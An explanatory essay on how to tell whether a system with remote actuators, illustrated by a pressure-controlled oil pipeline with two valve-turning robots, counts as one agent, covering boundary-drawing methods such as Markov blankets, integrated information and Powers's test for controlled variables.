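# How to tell whether a system with remote actuators is one agent

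## What it means to ask whether a distributed system is one agent

An actuator is a device that turns a command into physical change, such as a motor or a valve drive. In a system with remote actuators, these devices are located away from the part that works out what to do. Pipelines, power grids, teleoperated robots and automated laboratories all have remote actuators. Because only signals connect the parts, it is often unclear whether the thing that acts is the whole installation, the computer that issues the commands, or each device that carries them out.

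Whether a distributed system is one agent is a question of individuation, which means settling what counts as one agent and what separates it from another. Biologists face the same problem with organisms. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on the identity of software agents, describes a biological individual in its glossary as something that "counts as one thing rather than as a sum of parts".

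### One pipeline, three descriptions

Suppose a pipeline carries oil between two towns 100 km apart. At each end, a legged robot stands beside a valve with a handwheel. Gauges on the line send pressure readings to a computer in a control room, and the computer sends commands by radio to both robots. The aim is to hold the pressure at 50 bar. The robot at the inlet adjusts how much oil enters, and the robot at the outlet adjusts how much leaves.

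Apart from the robots, this is ordinary practice. *Control room management*, a US rule in the eCFR, applies to pipeline operators whose staff work from a control room through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from remote sites and sends commands to them.

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a control loop as sensors, a controller, actuators and the communication between them. On the pipeline, the gauges are the sensors. The computer is the controller, which turns sensed information into commands. It compares each reading with the target of 50 bar and works out how far each wheel should turn. The robots are the actuators. The plant, the physical process under control, is the pipe with its valves and the oil inside. Pressure is the controlled variable, which the system keeps near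 a target by opposing disturbances. If a refinery at the far end draws more oil, the pressure falls, the gauges send a lower reading, and the loop runs again.

A simple model treats the pressure p as equal along the whole line. It then changes in proportion to the difference between inflow and outflow:

dp/dt = k(q_in − q_out)

where k depends on the pipe and the oil. Only the difference matters, so either robot can correct a fall in pressure, one by raising the inflow and the other by cutting the outflow.

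"Actuator" is a relative term, though, and most of the difficulty in counting agents comes from this. Each robot has joint sensors, an onboard computer and motors, so it contains control loops of its own, which run much faster than the loop that holds the pressure. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a humanoid control system, Helix 02, whose lowest layer issues joint commands 1,000 times a second. A robot that is only an actuator in the pressure loop is also a system that senses and corrects its own balance.

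One way to describe the whole arrangement is as a single agent. The gauges, computer, radio links and robots together hold the pressure, and no part could do it alone, because the computer cannot turn a wheel and neither robot receives readings from the whole line. On this description, the robots are roughly like a person's hands.

It is just as natural to see two agents. Each robot walks to its valve, finds a grip, and tries another if the wheel slips. If the computer merely passes on the pressure and leaves each robot to settle how far to turn, all the selecting of actions happens at the two ends. (If the computer selects too, this way of counting gives three.)

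The computer could instead be the agent and the robots its tools, doing the same job as a motor bolted to the valve, though they are more elaborate. In that case, the agent ends at the control room wall.

A list of a system's parts doesn't settle whether it is one agent. *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark for real-time control of many robot arms, compares three arrangements: a single software agent controlling the arms, a controller directing one worker per arm, and the workers without a controller. Labels don't settle the question either. Boer and Sileno observe in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that engineers often call the components of AI systems agents even when the components have little autonomy and a central program runs the whole workflow.

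### Working definitions of an agent

The count also depends on how broadly "agent" is defined. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines it very broadly, as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a person, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. By that definition, the computer, each robot and the company that owns the pipe are all agents, and perhaps the valves are too. Such a broad definition is harmless in a book about building agents, where the builder has already chosen what to build, but it is of little use for counting them.

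Philosophers usually require much more. The standard conception, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It holds that a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally, and it ties acting intentionally closely to acting for reasons. Davidson's causal theory adds that the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, must cause the action in the right way. It is doubtful that a pressure controller has any such states. On Daniel Dennett's alternative, it is appropriate to ascribe agency to a system where doing so helps to predict its behaviour successfully, so it is enough if "it wants 50 bar" predicts what the pipeline will do.

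A third approach starts from living things. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions for agency in 2009, which *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) restates as jointly necessary and sufficient. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality). Doing so must give it norms of its own, which are the conditions under which it stays viable (normativity). It must also regulate its exchange with the environment according to those norms, and so be the source of its actions (interactional asymmetry). A simple cell that produces its own membrane and moves along a sugar gradient meets these conditions. The pipeline does not, because engineers drew its boundary and chose the 50 bar figure.

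The argument for requiring a system to draw its own boundary, as *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports it, is that if an outside agent has to say where the system stops, something else must set that agent's boundary, and so on without end. The paper replies that what initiates an action can be treated separately from what sets the boundary. That seems right for machines. Requiring a self-drawn boundary rules out nearly every artefact, so although the requirement may be true of life, it doesn't help an engineer distinguish two robots connected by radio from one robot with two arms.

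*Physical AI* takes a position between these. It describes a physical agent as a unit with a goal and some autonomy that senses the physical situation, chooses and carries out actions that its body makes possible, and adjusts its later behaviour according to the results. On this account, autonomy is a matter of degree. An industrial arm that repeats a fixed welding path has little autonomy, however precise its feedback control, because it makes almost no task-level choices. A pipeline computer that applies one fixed formula would also have little, and one that can reroute oil or call for a repair would have more.

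From here on, the working definition of an agent is roughly a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to what it senses.

### Whether, which parts, and how many

"Is it one agent?" combines three questions: whether there is an agent at all, which parts belong to it, and how many agents there are at a given time. The answer to one does not always determine the answers to the others.

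A system can be a single entity without being an agent. Biehl (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses a mathematical test to find entities in simple model universes. A pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Living organisms plausibly pass, since partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. Biehl points out that soap bubbles do too, though nobody considers them agents. But we can't establish agency before looking for entities, because goal-directedness shows only in a sequence of actions and perceptions over time, and we need to know which entity that sequence belongs to. In practice, one has to propose a candidate and then test it.

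People may agree that an agent is controlling the pressure in a pipeline but disagree about whether the robots are part of it. Pipeline inspectors face a modest version of this problem. When several human controllers share a shift, the inspection form of the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission calls for each to have a clear domain of responsibility, which includes consoles, phones and radios as well as a stretch of pipe. The answer may also depend on the task being considered. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) raises the more general difficulty that agents can extend their cognition into their environment, which makes it hard to tell where the agent ends.

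A list of parts does not settle how many agents there are either. *Physical AI* allows a large installation to be an agent and to contain smaller agents, each with its own loop, so the pipeline could be one agent at the level of pressure and two at the level of walking and gripping. The count depends on the time as well as the level. When one human controller relieves another, both are at the desk for a while, and the training slides in *Roles and Responsibilities*, from the US pipeline safety regulator PHMSA, include the question of when responsibility passes during the overlap. Even a single body does not guarantee a single agent, as the debate over split-brain patients shows.

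### Distance in space and distance in influence

Distance is often a good guide to whether parts belong to the same system, but two robots 100 km apart are not necessarily two separate things. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains why. The parts of a system can be grouped by how intensely they interact. In most physical and biological systems, the parts that interact intensely are also close together, so grouping by distance gives much the same result. Nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions because they allow strong and very specific interactions at great distances.

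Two kinds of separation therefore need separate names. Spatial separation is distance between parts that are not mechanically connected. Causal separation is a limit on how parts influence each other, whether from delay, a low data rate, signal loss or the lack of any path. Real systems can have either kind of separation, both or neither.

| | Tightly linked | Weakly linked |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | Two arms on one robot, wired to one onboard computer | Two robots at neighbouring valves, from different firms, with no data link |
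| **Far** | The two pipeline robots on a fast, reliable link to one computer | The same two robots on a link that fails for hours, each acting on its own gauge |

Designs such as the one in *Distributed Agent System* (2026) belong in the far, weakly linked cell. In that design, industrial robots and other devices work under tight limits on communication and make their own decisions without central dispatch. How tight a limit is depends on the process being controlled. A two-second delay hardly matters for a pressure that drifts over several minutes, but it would make a walking robot fall.

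Parts can also influence each other without exchanging signals. If the inlet robot opens its valve, the pressure eventually rises at the outlet, even if the robots have no radio contact. *Physical AI* represents these two kinds of path in separate graphs. One has edges for physical dependencies, such as the flow of material from one device to another. The other has edges for exchanges of information, and its nodes include the computers. On the pipeline, the oil connects the two valve stations in the physical graph, while in the information graph each robot may be connected only to the controller.

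It also matters which parts are far apart. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a robot, a camera, a conveyor and two sensors share one small sorting workstation. Software agents write the workstation's control program using a language model that runs in a remote cloud. The actuators are therefore close together while much of the deciding happens far away, although the finished program runs on a small computer on the local network. The pipeline can have the reverse arrangement. If each robot has its own pressure controller, each controller sits next to its actuator while the actuators remain 100 km apart.

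When the distance between a controller and an actuator causes delay, the actuator has to make more decisions itself. A robot that can't wait for a distant computer to keep it upright has to balance itself, and the more it does itself, the less it looks like the hand of a larger agent. Distance between actuators doesn't have this effect. With a good link to each, a controller can run two robots 100 km apart as easily as two in the same shed. The distance between the robots starts to matter when each has to make choices based on something only the other can sense.

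### What depends on the answer

The most obvious reason the question matters is that the two descriptions lead to different predictions if the radio fails, though both fit the robots' behaviour while it works. If the robots are tools, they should stand idle or finish the last command, and the pressure should drift. If they are two agents that share a target, each should keep correcting the pressure using its own gauge.

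Asking whether a distributed system is one agent can also be a question about credit and blame. In US law a pipeline "controller" is a person, and the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes operational authority and accountability as well as remote control. PHMSA (2018) states in its control-room guidance that someone in a control room who directs a field technician to move a valve is also a controller. That settles who holds a legal duty, but it hardly makes the technician an actuator, because the technician can refuse or notice that it is the wrong valve. The PHMSA (2009) rule also requires pipeline operators to review reportable accidents to determine whether control-room actions contributed to them.

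The number of agents doesn't affect liability when the law only needs to tie an action to a responsible human, since the company answers for the pipeline whatever the count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "thin" identity. They argue that it will not be enough for AI agents that pursue goals their owners can neither foresee nor monitor, because the law will then have to give the agents themselves incentives. A sanction that falls on the wrong agent deters nobody, so the law will also need "thick" identity, which sets boundaries between actors with distinct and coherent goals. This argument gives courts no reason to count a pressure controller that cannot respond to a fine.

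Where an engineer should intervene depends on how many agents there are, even when nobody is to blame. Suppose outflow exceeds inflow by 10 litres a second. The inlet robot raises the inflow by 10 and the outlet robot cuts the outflow by 10, so inflow now exceeds outflow by 10 and the pressure climbs as fast as it was falling. If one controller issued both commands, the engineer can correct the mistake in that controller. If two agents each made a correction that would have been exactly right alone, neither is faulty, and the engineer has to change how they coordinate, for instance by adding a rule that the outlet robot holds still unless the inlet valve is fully open.

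To judge whether a distributed system is one agent, we first draw a boundary around a candidate agent, then identify the controller responsible for the task and work out what it can control from that distance. Next, we decide whether each remote device is a body part, a tool or a further agent. We then test whether the system's separate decision points, the places where it chooses an action from local information, act as one. Last, we consider the hardest cases, in which minds and bodies do not match one to one, or a system loses, divides or merges control while it runs.

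## Drawing the boundary around the candidate agent

There are broadly two ways to choose which parts of a system to test as a candidate agent. An engineer can start from a task, such as holding the pressure at 50 bar, and include every part needed to do it. A modeller can instead work out which parts influence which others and look for a boundary in the pattern of influence.

### Starting from a task

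*Physical AI* starts from the task and sets the boundary by three criteria: command authority, observable outcomes, and the allocation of responsibility to people or other systems. On the pipeline, command authority includes both robots because the computer's orders move them. It excludes a booster pump that belongs to another company, even one in the same shed. Observable outcomes include the pressure gauges, because without them the system can't detect whether turning the wheel worked. The allocation of responsibility can exclude the human controller who chooses the 50 bar figure and authorises emergency shutdowns, provided someone has stated that these jobs are the human's.

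A boundary drawn this way doesn't have to follow the site fence or the list of networked devices. The control-room printer is on the network but outside the boundary, because it plays no part in controlling the pressure. Objects the agent works on usually count as part of the environment, even while a robot is gripping them, so the handwheel and the oil are outside it too.

The boundary also has to enclose a complete loop. The installation can be credited with holding the pressure only if the boundary includes the equipment that turns the valves, the measurements that show the result, and something that revises the actions when conditions change. If the computer only recommends a quarter-turn and a person decides whether to make it, the computer is what *Physical AI* calls a digital agent, whose actions mainly change information. A timer that opens the inlet valve at six every morning automates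 the turning, but if an operator makes all the adjustments, it is the operator who adapts to changing conditions.

The same machine can be described in several ways. An entity-level view treats one coherent body as a unit, a composite view separates subsystems that share a mission, and a system-level view covers resources spread over a site or region. For example, a wheeled robot with an arm is one entity in a study of transport. In a study of gripping, it is a composite of base and arm, because where the base stops determines what the arm can reach. In an automated laboratory, it is one resource among many. *Physical AI* presents these views as ways of analysing a system, not as grades of autonomy, and recommends whichever one fits the capability being explained.

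Where to draw the boundary around a candidate agent depends on which outcome we credit to it, even when the equipment stays the same. In 2020, Burger and colleagues used a mobile robot to connect laboratory stations in a search for photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a chemical reaction. The robot was enough to move a vial to the next station, but the search also needed the stations and the software that selected the experiments, so a boundary drawn for the search has to include them.

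A truck that carries a delivery drone is a harder case, because the two vehicles separate. In a routing problem that Murray and Chu formulated in 2015, the drone leaves the truck, serves a customer and meets the truck again at a recovery site. If the truck arrives at time t_C and waits for w_C, and the drone arrives at t_D and waits for w_D, they meet only if

t_C + w_C = t_D + w_D

and the flight is possible only if the drone's battery can cover it with a reserve to spare. A drone that arrives at 10:20 has to wait six minutes for a truck that arrives at 10:26. If the battery is too small for the trip, the truck has to take another route. Each vehicle's plan therefore constrains the other's, although nothing joins them in the air.

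That dependence alone does not make them one agent. *Physical AI* finds the composite description useful when a single mission executive, the part that plans and supervises the mission, is responsible for both delivery and recovery. If the vehicles have independently assigned goals, it is better to treat them as separate agents that have arranged to meet. In the original problem, a human also drives the truck, so anyone who credits the composite with a round of deliveries has to say whether it includes the driver.

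The same reasoning applied to all three examples gives different boundaries for different outcomes:

| Outcome to be credited | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A vial reaches the next station | The mobile robot | The stations and the experiment-selection software |
| A photocatalyst search | The robot, the stations and the software | The chemists who set the aim |
| A parcel reaches one address | The drone | The truck that launched it |
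| A round of deliveries with the drone recovered | The drone, the truck and the program that routes both | The depot that loads them |
| The outlet wheel makes a quarter-turn | The outlet robot | The computer and the inlet robot |
| The pressure stays at 50 bar | The gauges, the computer, the radio links and both robots | The oil, the valves and the person who sets the target |

*Physical AI* uses separate graphs for physical dependencies and information exchange, which can help check whether a proposed boundary can deliver its outcome. An actuator belongs inside the boundary when commands reach it through the information graph and its effects reach the controlled variable through the physical graph. The graphs are separate because a message can reach places that a physical action can't. A factory can instantly reassign a part to another machine, but the part stays where it is if no conveyor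 runs there. Similarly, the outlet robot may receive every command and still have no effect on the pressure if a closed isolation valve cuts its section off from the line. The refinery affects the pressure whenever it draws oil, but it receives no commands from the computer, so it belongs to the environment.

The criteria can give different answers. Suppose the pipeline's computer commands the outlet robot, but a contractor owns the robot and answers for whatever it does. The robot is then inside the boundary by command authority but outside it by responsibility. Command authority is the right criterion for predicting the pressure, and responsibility is probably the right one for dividing a repair bill. To use the task-based method, one therefore has to specify the purpose of drawing the boundary as well as the task.

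### What the agent can change at will

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, also needs a boundary between agent and environment, but places it much closer in. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. The online notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reproduce the passage, which says that a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors usually count as environment, as do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The reward also counts as external, though it is presumably computed inside the body.

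For example, a motor controller can choose any command, but how fast the motor then turns depends on the load, the friction and the supply voltage, so the command is the agent's and the rotation is an event in the world. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook section, describes an agent that issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. It may not get 12 rolls, because the message could go astray, the shop could have run out, or the price could have changed. On the pipeline, "open the inlet by a quarter-turn" is also only a command, because the radio may drop it or the wheel may have seized.

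By this rule, both pipeline robots are part of the environment, and so is a motor bolted to the side of the computer. Distance does not matter, because something can go wrong between the choice and the movement over a 10 cm wire as well as over a 100 km radio link. How well the agent knows the environment does not matter either, since Sutton and Barto do not assume that the environment is unknown to it. The computer may hold a very accurate model of how the robots behave without the robots becoming part of the agent.

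This rule is a sensible way to set up a learning problem, since it separates what the program has to learn to choose from what it has to learn to expect. It works less well as an account of what an agent is. An agent can't change any of its physical parts entirely at will, since memory fills up and processors overheat, so a strict reading of the rule leaves almost nothing inside the agent. The rule also assumes we already know whose choices we are asking about. If the agent is the outlet robot's own walking program, the pressure command is part of its environment, because the program can't change what it is told to do. The rule therefore doesn't determine how many agents there are, only where the boundary of each one lies once we have picked it out.

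### Markov blankets

A method that starts from causal structure doesn't require specifying a task or listing the choosers in advance. The most widely used idea is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Given the current states of the inside and the blanket, learning anything else about the world doesn't improve a prediction of what the inside will do next.

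Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, gives a version for systems that change over time. Let X_t be the state of the inside at time t and E_t the state of the environment. Let Π_E(E_t) be the portion of the environment that acts on the inside, and Π_X(X_t) the portion of the inside that acts on the environment. Fagan calls these portions ports, and together they form a Markov blanket if

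X_{t+1} ⊥ E_t | X_t, Π_E(E_t)

E_{t+1} ⊥ X_t | E_t, Π_X(X_t)

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

One way to draw the boundary is to put only the computer inside, with gauge readings coming in and commands going out. If the outlet gauge reads 48 bar, the cause could be a leak or high demand from a refinery, but given the reading and the contents of the computer's memory, the cause makes no difference to the next command. A Markov blanket requires that the outside affect the computer only through the readings, and that the computer affect the outside only through the commands. Both conditions can hold here, so the computer has a Markov blanket with the robots outside it.

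The computer and the two robots together also have a Markov blanket. Its ports are the gauge readings and the forces at the handwheels and at the ground under the robots' feet. Each robot has a blanket of its own, and so does the whole installation, valves included. Even the inlet robot plus half of the computer's memory has one, though its list of ports would be long. Wherever we cut a system in two, the complete set of variables that act across the cut will serve as a blanket, so having a Markov blanket can't single out an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists the Markov blanket among several valid ways to express a boundary and argues that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries.

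Blankets also make it hard to track an agent over time. Biehl observes that many methods pick out structures separately at each moment and then have to match them from one moment to the next. This goes wrong when entities collide, appear or disappear, and Biehl finds the problem in Karl Friston's 2013 Markov-blanket model of a living organism. On the pipeline, it would arise when a charged robot takes over the outlet valve from one with a flat battery. There is one blanket before the exchange and one after it, but the independence conditions don't determine whether both enclose the same agent.

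### Integrated information and causal borders

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi and others developed as a theory of consciousness, provides a stricter test. One can use it to find borders without accepting its claims about consciousness. The idea is that a set of parts forms a whole only if every way of cutting it in two destroys some of the constraints that the parts place on one another. The quantity Φ (phi) measures the damage from the least damaging cut:

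Φ(s) = min_Ψ D( C(s) ; C(Ψ(s)) )

Here s is the current state of the set, and C(s) contains all the constraints that its parts, individually and in combination, place on the set's own past and next states. Ψ is a cut, and D measures how much the cut changes those constraints. Each cut blocks the influence of one portion of the set on the rest but leaves the reverse influence intact.

Suppose there are two switches, A and B, and each copies the other's last position. If we block A's influence on B, we can no longer predict B's next position from A's. The same happens in reverse if we block B's influence on A. Every cut loses information, so Φ is above zero. Now add a lamp that copies A. The lamp has no influence on the switches, so blocking its influence on them changes nothing, and Φ for the set of three is zero. The lamp is therefore outside the boundary, even though it follows A perfectly.

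In this theory, a causal border encloses a set at which Φ reaches a maximum. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) works out the border of an animat, a simulated animal with a small network for a brain. The animat moves left and right along the bottom of a 16-by-36 grid while blocks drift down. It has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid blocks 4 or 5 units wide, and it succeeds in 97.7% of trials. Two upward-facing sensors feed three interconnected internal nodes, A, B and C, which drive two motors.

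The motors send nothing back to the rest of the network. Any set that contains a motor along with A, B and C can therefore be cut without making any difference, like the set with the lamp, and its Φ is zero. Adding a sensor also gives zero, because influence runs only from the sensors to the internal nodes. Φ can be positive only where a directed path leads from every element to every other, and in the animat A, B and C form such a set. Removing one of the three also lowers Φ. The border therefore runs around A, B and C, and Albantakis and colleagues accept that the animat's sensors and motors are technically part of its environment.

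Sutton and Barto also place motors outside the agent, but in reinforcement learning the reason is that the agent's control over them is incomplete, whereas the animat's motors are outside because they have no influence on what drives them. If an engineer wired a position signal from each motor back to the internal nodes, the motors would still be part of a learning program's environment, but the integrated-information test would no longer exclude them automatically.

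The amount of integration depends on the scale at which the system is described. Albantakis and colleagues also built the animat from 72 logic gates, 43 of which make up A, B and C. The border falls in the same place at both scales, but Φ is lower for the gates (0.032) than for the nodes. At the level of gates, the least damaging cut affects only the two gates it separates, whereas at the level of nodes the same cut also disturbs how A and C together constrain B. The search established that adding or removing any element lowers Φ, but it was not exhaustive, so a smaller group among the 43 gates, or a grouping at an intermediate scale, might have a higher value.

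For the pipeline, the border depends on the wiring. If the computer only sends commands, the robots are outside the border, like the animat's motors. If each robot reports its wheel position and the computer uses the report, directed paths run both ways and the border might include the robots. Finding out would require comparing Φ across the candidate sets, a huge calculation for real machines. It seems odd that one small return signal could determine whether the robots are included when the pressure would behave almost the same without it. A defender could reply that this signal is what allows the robots to constrain the computer.

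The control loop also carries each robot's influence back to the computer through the oil and the gauges. This doesn't help place the robots inside the boundary, because the calculation holds everything outside the candidate set fixed. Including the oil and the gauges in the candidate set would close the loop, but the boundary could then enclose the oil too. That may be a fair description of a tightly coupled process, but it would remove the line an engineer needs between the controller and the plant.

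A movement can come from within an agent even when the motors that produce it are outside the agent's border. In the animat, moving left consists of one motor being on and the other off. When Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes gate by gate, each motor's state had its own cause, and nothing explained why the two occurred together. At the level of nodes, the joint state had its own cause, made up of one sensor and two internal nodes. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of analysis to animats whose motors reset before every step, so those motors also sent nothing back. Animats that evolved with one sensor had to rely more on memory than those with two. In the one-sensor animats that learned the task well, the internal nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of movement. A pair of valve turns 100 km apart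 could likewise come from within an agent that does not include the valves.

### Choosing the boundary by optimisation

Fagan proposes to settle the choice among many blankets by treating it as an optimisation problem. An admissible boundary first has to be closed, which means that the environment acts on the inside only through the ports. It also has to preserve the distinctions that the system needs for prediction and control, and it should not carry variables that serve no purpose. Among the boundaries that qualify, the best is the one that makes the system most efficient. One of the two efficiencies is

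χ = W_causal / I_irr

where W_causal is the useful work that the system brings about in its environment and I_irr is the information it irreversibly processes, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Fagan calls this ratio intelligence. The other efficiency divides the work by the information that the system preserves.

Suppose a boundary with pressure readings from both ends yields 100 units of useful work for 50 nats processed, so χ is 2. Adding a feed of football results leaves the work unchanged but raises the processing to 60 nats, because the system has to take in the results and later erase them, and χ falls to about 1.7. Leaving out the outlet gauge instead cuts the processing to 40 nats, but the controller then misses half the disturbances, so the work drops to 60 units and χ to 1.5. The original boundary has the highest χ because it includes all the relevant distinctions and no superfluous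 ones.

This improves on blankets alone because it gives a reason to prefer one boundary to another, but it still requires a task. Fagan counts work as useful only if it serves goals specified from outside, so someone has to supply the 50 bar target before the optimisation can begin. With two efficiencies, there is also no guarantee that one boundary maximises both. On the pipeline, the ratio seems to favour leaving the robots out. Their balancing alone takes far more information processing than the pressure control does. Leaving them out excludes that processing from the ratio but still counts their work as a downstream effect of the computer's commands. Whether that is the right result depends on whether one is interested in the computer or the installation, so the original problem remains.

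### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues argue that this problem is not specific to any one method. They divide Barandiaran's account of agency into four conditions and claim that applying each one requires a prior choice. Deciding what the individual is requires choosing a boundary. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on what the person is doing with it. Deciding whether the system is the source of its actions requires choosing the variables in the causal model. Identifying goals also requires a choice, because some goal fits any behaviour. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having the goal of doing so.

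The last choice is what counts as adapting. A fixed formula that turns pressure into wheel position adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if the formula itself has to change. Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, and argue that agency exists only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest exploring a principle drawn from Dennett, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best.

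They also call the choices arbitrary, which goes further than the argument requires. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it against the platform or another train, but a speedometer can still be wrong. Similarly, once the outcome and the variables are fixed, facts about the pipeline exclude most of the candidates. For example, a system without pressure readings cannot hold 50 bar against unforeseen demands, whichever frame one chooses.

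More than one boundary can survive, though. Suppose the robots' grip slips on one turn in ten. If the boundary encloses only the computer, the agent may be flawless, but a tenth of its orders are not carried out. If the boundary also encloses the robots, the valves work properly and the agent fumbles a tenth of its turns. Both descriptions predict the same pressures, but they differ on the best strategy, because an agent that includes the robots could change its grip, while an agent that ends at the computer could only repeat the order. Abel and colleagues cite a formal result of this kind by Nan Jiang, who showed in 2019 that quantities such as a learning agent's optimal policy depend on where the boundary lies.

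A narrow boundary around the software suits someone who can rewrite the software but can't change the robots, while someone who is also buying new grippers needs a wider boundary that includes the robots. The right boundary depends on the purpose, but once the purpose is fixed, not every boundary is acceptable. Problems arise mainly when people count agents for one purpose and reuse that count for another. For example, a report might treat an installation as one agent for pressure control, and someone might later cite it as evidence that only one party can be at fault.

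### How a wrong boundary shows itself

A boundary that is too narrow tends to leave some of the candidate's behaviour unexplained. Suppose an engineer draws the boundary around the pipeline computer and lists the gauge readings as its only input. On cold nights, the computer orders smaller turns at the same pressures. The weather helps predict the commands even when the readings and the computer's memory are known, so the independence condition for a Markov blanket fails. The explanation is that the robots also report their battery levels, and the computer orders smaller turns when the cold has drained their batteries. The engineer can either add these reports to the inputs or move the robots inside the boundary. Crediting the photocatalyst robot with the whole search would leave a similar gap, because nothing inside the robot explains the order in which it visits the stations.

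A narrow boundary can also leave out the evidence that an action succeeded. *Physical AI* notes that sending the command to close a door does not establish that the door is closed. A candidate that can issue commands but has no internal state or incoming signal showing whether they worked may be an agent with respect to issuing commands, but not yet with respect to the door.

A boundary that is too wide includes parts that don't contribute to control. The printer, the football results and a third gauge that duplicates the second can all be removed without any loss of control over the pressure. Removing parts and watching the outcome is a crude version of the intervention tests used to find the controller, and it can mislead when one part can substitute for another. Suppose each robot can change the flow by up to 10 litres a second. When the refinery draws an extra 10, either robot can compensate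 alone, so removing just one of them makes no difference. But both are needed when the refinery draws an extra 15. One therefore has to remove parts in combination, and over the full range of disturbances that the system is supposed to handle.

Drawing the boundary too wide can also hide the control. If we put the refinery inside the boundary, its extra demand is no longer a disturbance that the agent opposes. Instead, the agent lowers the pressure with one part and raises it with another, and "it keeps the pressure at 50 bar" is no longer a useful description of what it does. Including a part that has its own goals causes a related problem. If the truck driver regularly runs errands while the drone waits, treating both vehicles as one agent will lead us to predict meetings that don't happen.

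Starting with a boundary that is slightly too wide is usually safer, because a part that may contribute nothing can be tested by removing it and checking the result, but only if the model includes it. For the task of holding the pressure, a reasonable first candidate is the gauges, the computer, the radio links and both robots. Including the robots at this stage does not show that they are parts of the agent's body, since a tool or a second agent could also turn a valve on command.

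## Finding the controller responsible for the task

The controller of the candidate agent on the pipeline might be the computer, one of the robots, or a separate program in each robot. A wiring diagram rarely shows which, because some connections carry nothing relevant to the task and some parts only relay commands that originate in another part. A better way to find the controller is to interfere with the system and see how it responds.

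### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, held that organisms control what they sense rather than what they do. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind keeps adjusting the steering wheel so that the car stays in its lane. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that psychologists had failed to describe control from the controlling system's point of view.

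*The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) gave home-computer owners a test for finding out what a system controls. The experimenter picks something that can vary, disturbs it by different amounts and in different directions, and compares the result with what would be expected without any control. If the two are about the same, the test stops there. If the variable moves much less than predicted, something is opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for what it is and for how the system senses the variable. The experimenter then blocks that sensing, and the search is over if control disappears, but if control survives, the sensor was the wrong one.

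Powers illustrates the test with a life-sized statue that stays upright when someone pushes it. An iron rod might be bracing it from behind, in which case the prediction was wrong and nothing is controlling the tilt. But if the base tilts just enough to counter each push, and wires run from its motors to a black box a few yards away, the box may be the controller. Covering a photocell on a nearby stand only turns on the floodlights, and the statue still stays upright when pushed, so the photocell is not the box's sensor. The statue tips only when the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base. These gauges measure where the statue's weight presses down, so the box was controlling the position of that weight, which kept the visible angle constant.

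It might seem easier to record the system and look for correlations, but good control hides the very relationship one is looking for. In Powers's main experiment, a person watches three drifting cursors and uses a handle to hold one of them still. For the first cursor, the position C is the sum of a slow disturbance D, which the person can't see, and the handle position H:

C = D + H

To keep C at zero, the person has to make H equal to −D. Powers reports that the strength of the handle's correlation is typically 0.995 with the disturbance but only about 0.1 with the cursor. Someone relying on these correlations would conclude that the invisible disturbance moves the person's hand and the cursor is irrelevant. Similarly, in a year of pipeline logs, the valve positions would correlate strongly with the refinery's demand and hardly at all with the pressure, and an analyst might conclude that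 the refinery commands the robots.

The same experiment shows that steadiness is evidence of control only if the actuators can affect the variable. The handle moves the first and third cursors by equal amounts in the same direction, so nobody can use it to control the gap between them. If the pipeline robots could only change inflow and outflow together by the same amount, they could control how much oil passes through but not the pressure.

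### Running the test on a leak

All the numbers in this example are invented. An engineer opens a drain halfway along the line, which lets out 10 litres a second, like a leak. If each missing litre lowers the pressure by 0.001 bar, then in the simple model of the pipeline, with no control, the change after ten minutes (600 seconds) would be

Δp = 0.001 × (−10) × 600 = −6 bar

so the pressure would fall from 50 bar to 44. In fact it settles at 49.8. The inlet robot has raised the inflow by 6 litres a second and the outlet robot has cut the outflow by 4, which together cancel the leak. A smaller leak leads to smaller turns, and pumping extra oil in leads to turns the other way, so the opposition is systematic.

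The engineer then closes the drain, lets the pressure recover, and repeats the leak with one further intervention each time:

| Intervention during the leak | Pressure after 10 minutes | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 bar | Something opposes the leak |
| Lock both handwheels | 44.0 bar | The handwheels are the means of control |
| Freeze the robots' own gauges at 50 | 49.8 bar | Control does not depend on these gauges |
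| Freeze the readings sent to the computer at 50 | 44.0 bar | Control depends on these readings |
| Add 1 bar to the readings sent to the computer | 48.8 bar | The system holds the reading steady, whatever the true pressure |

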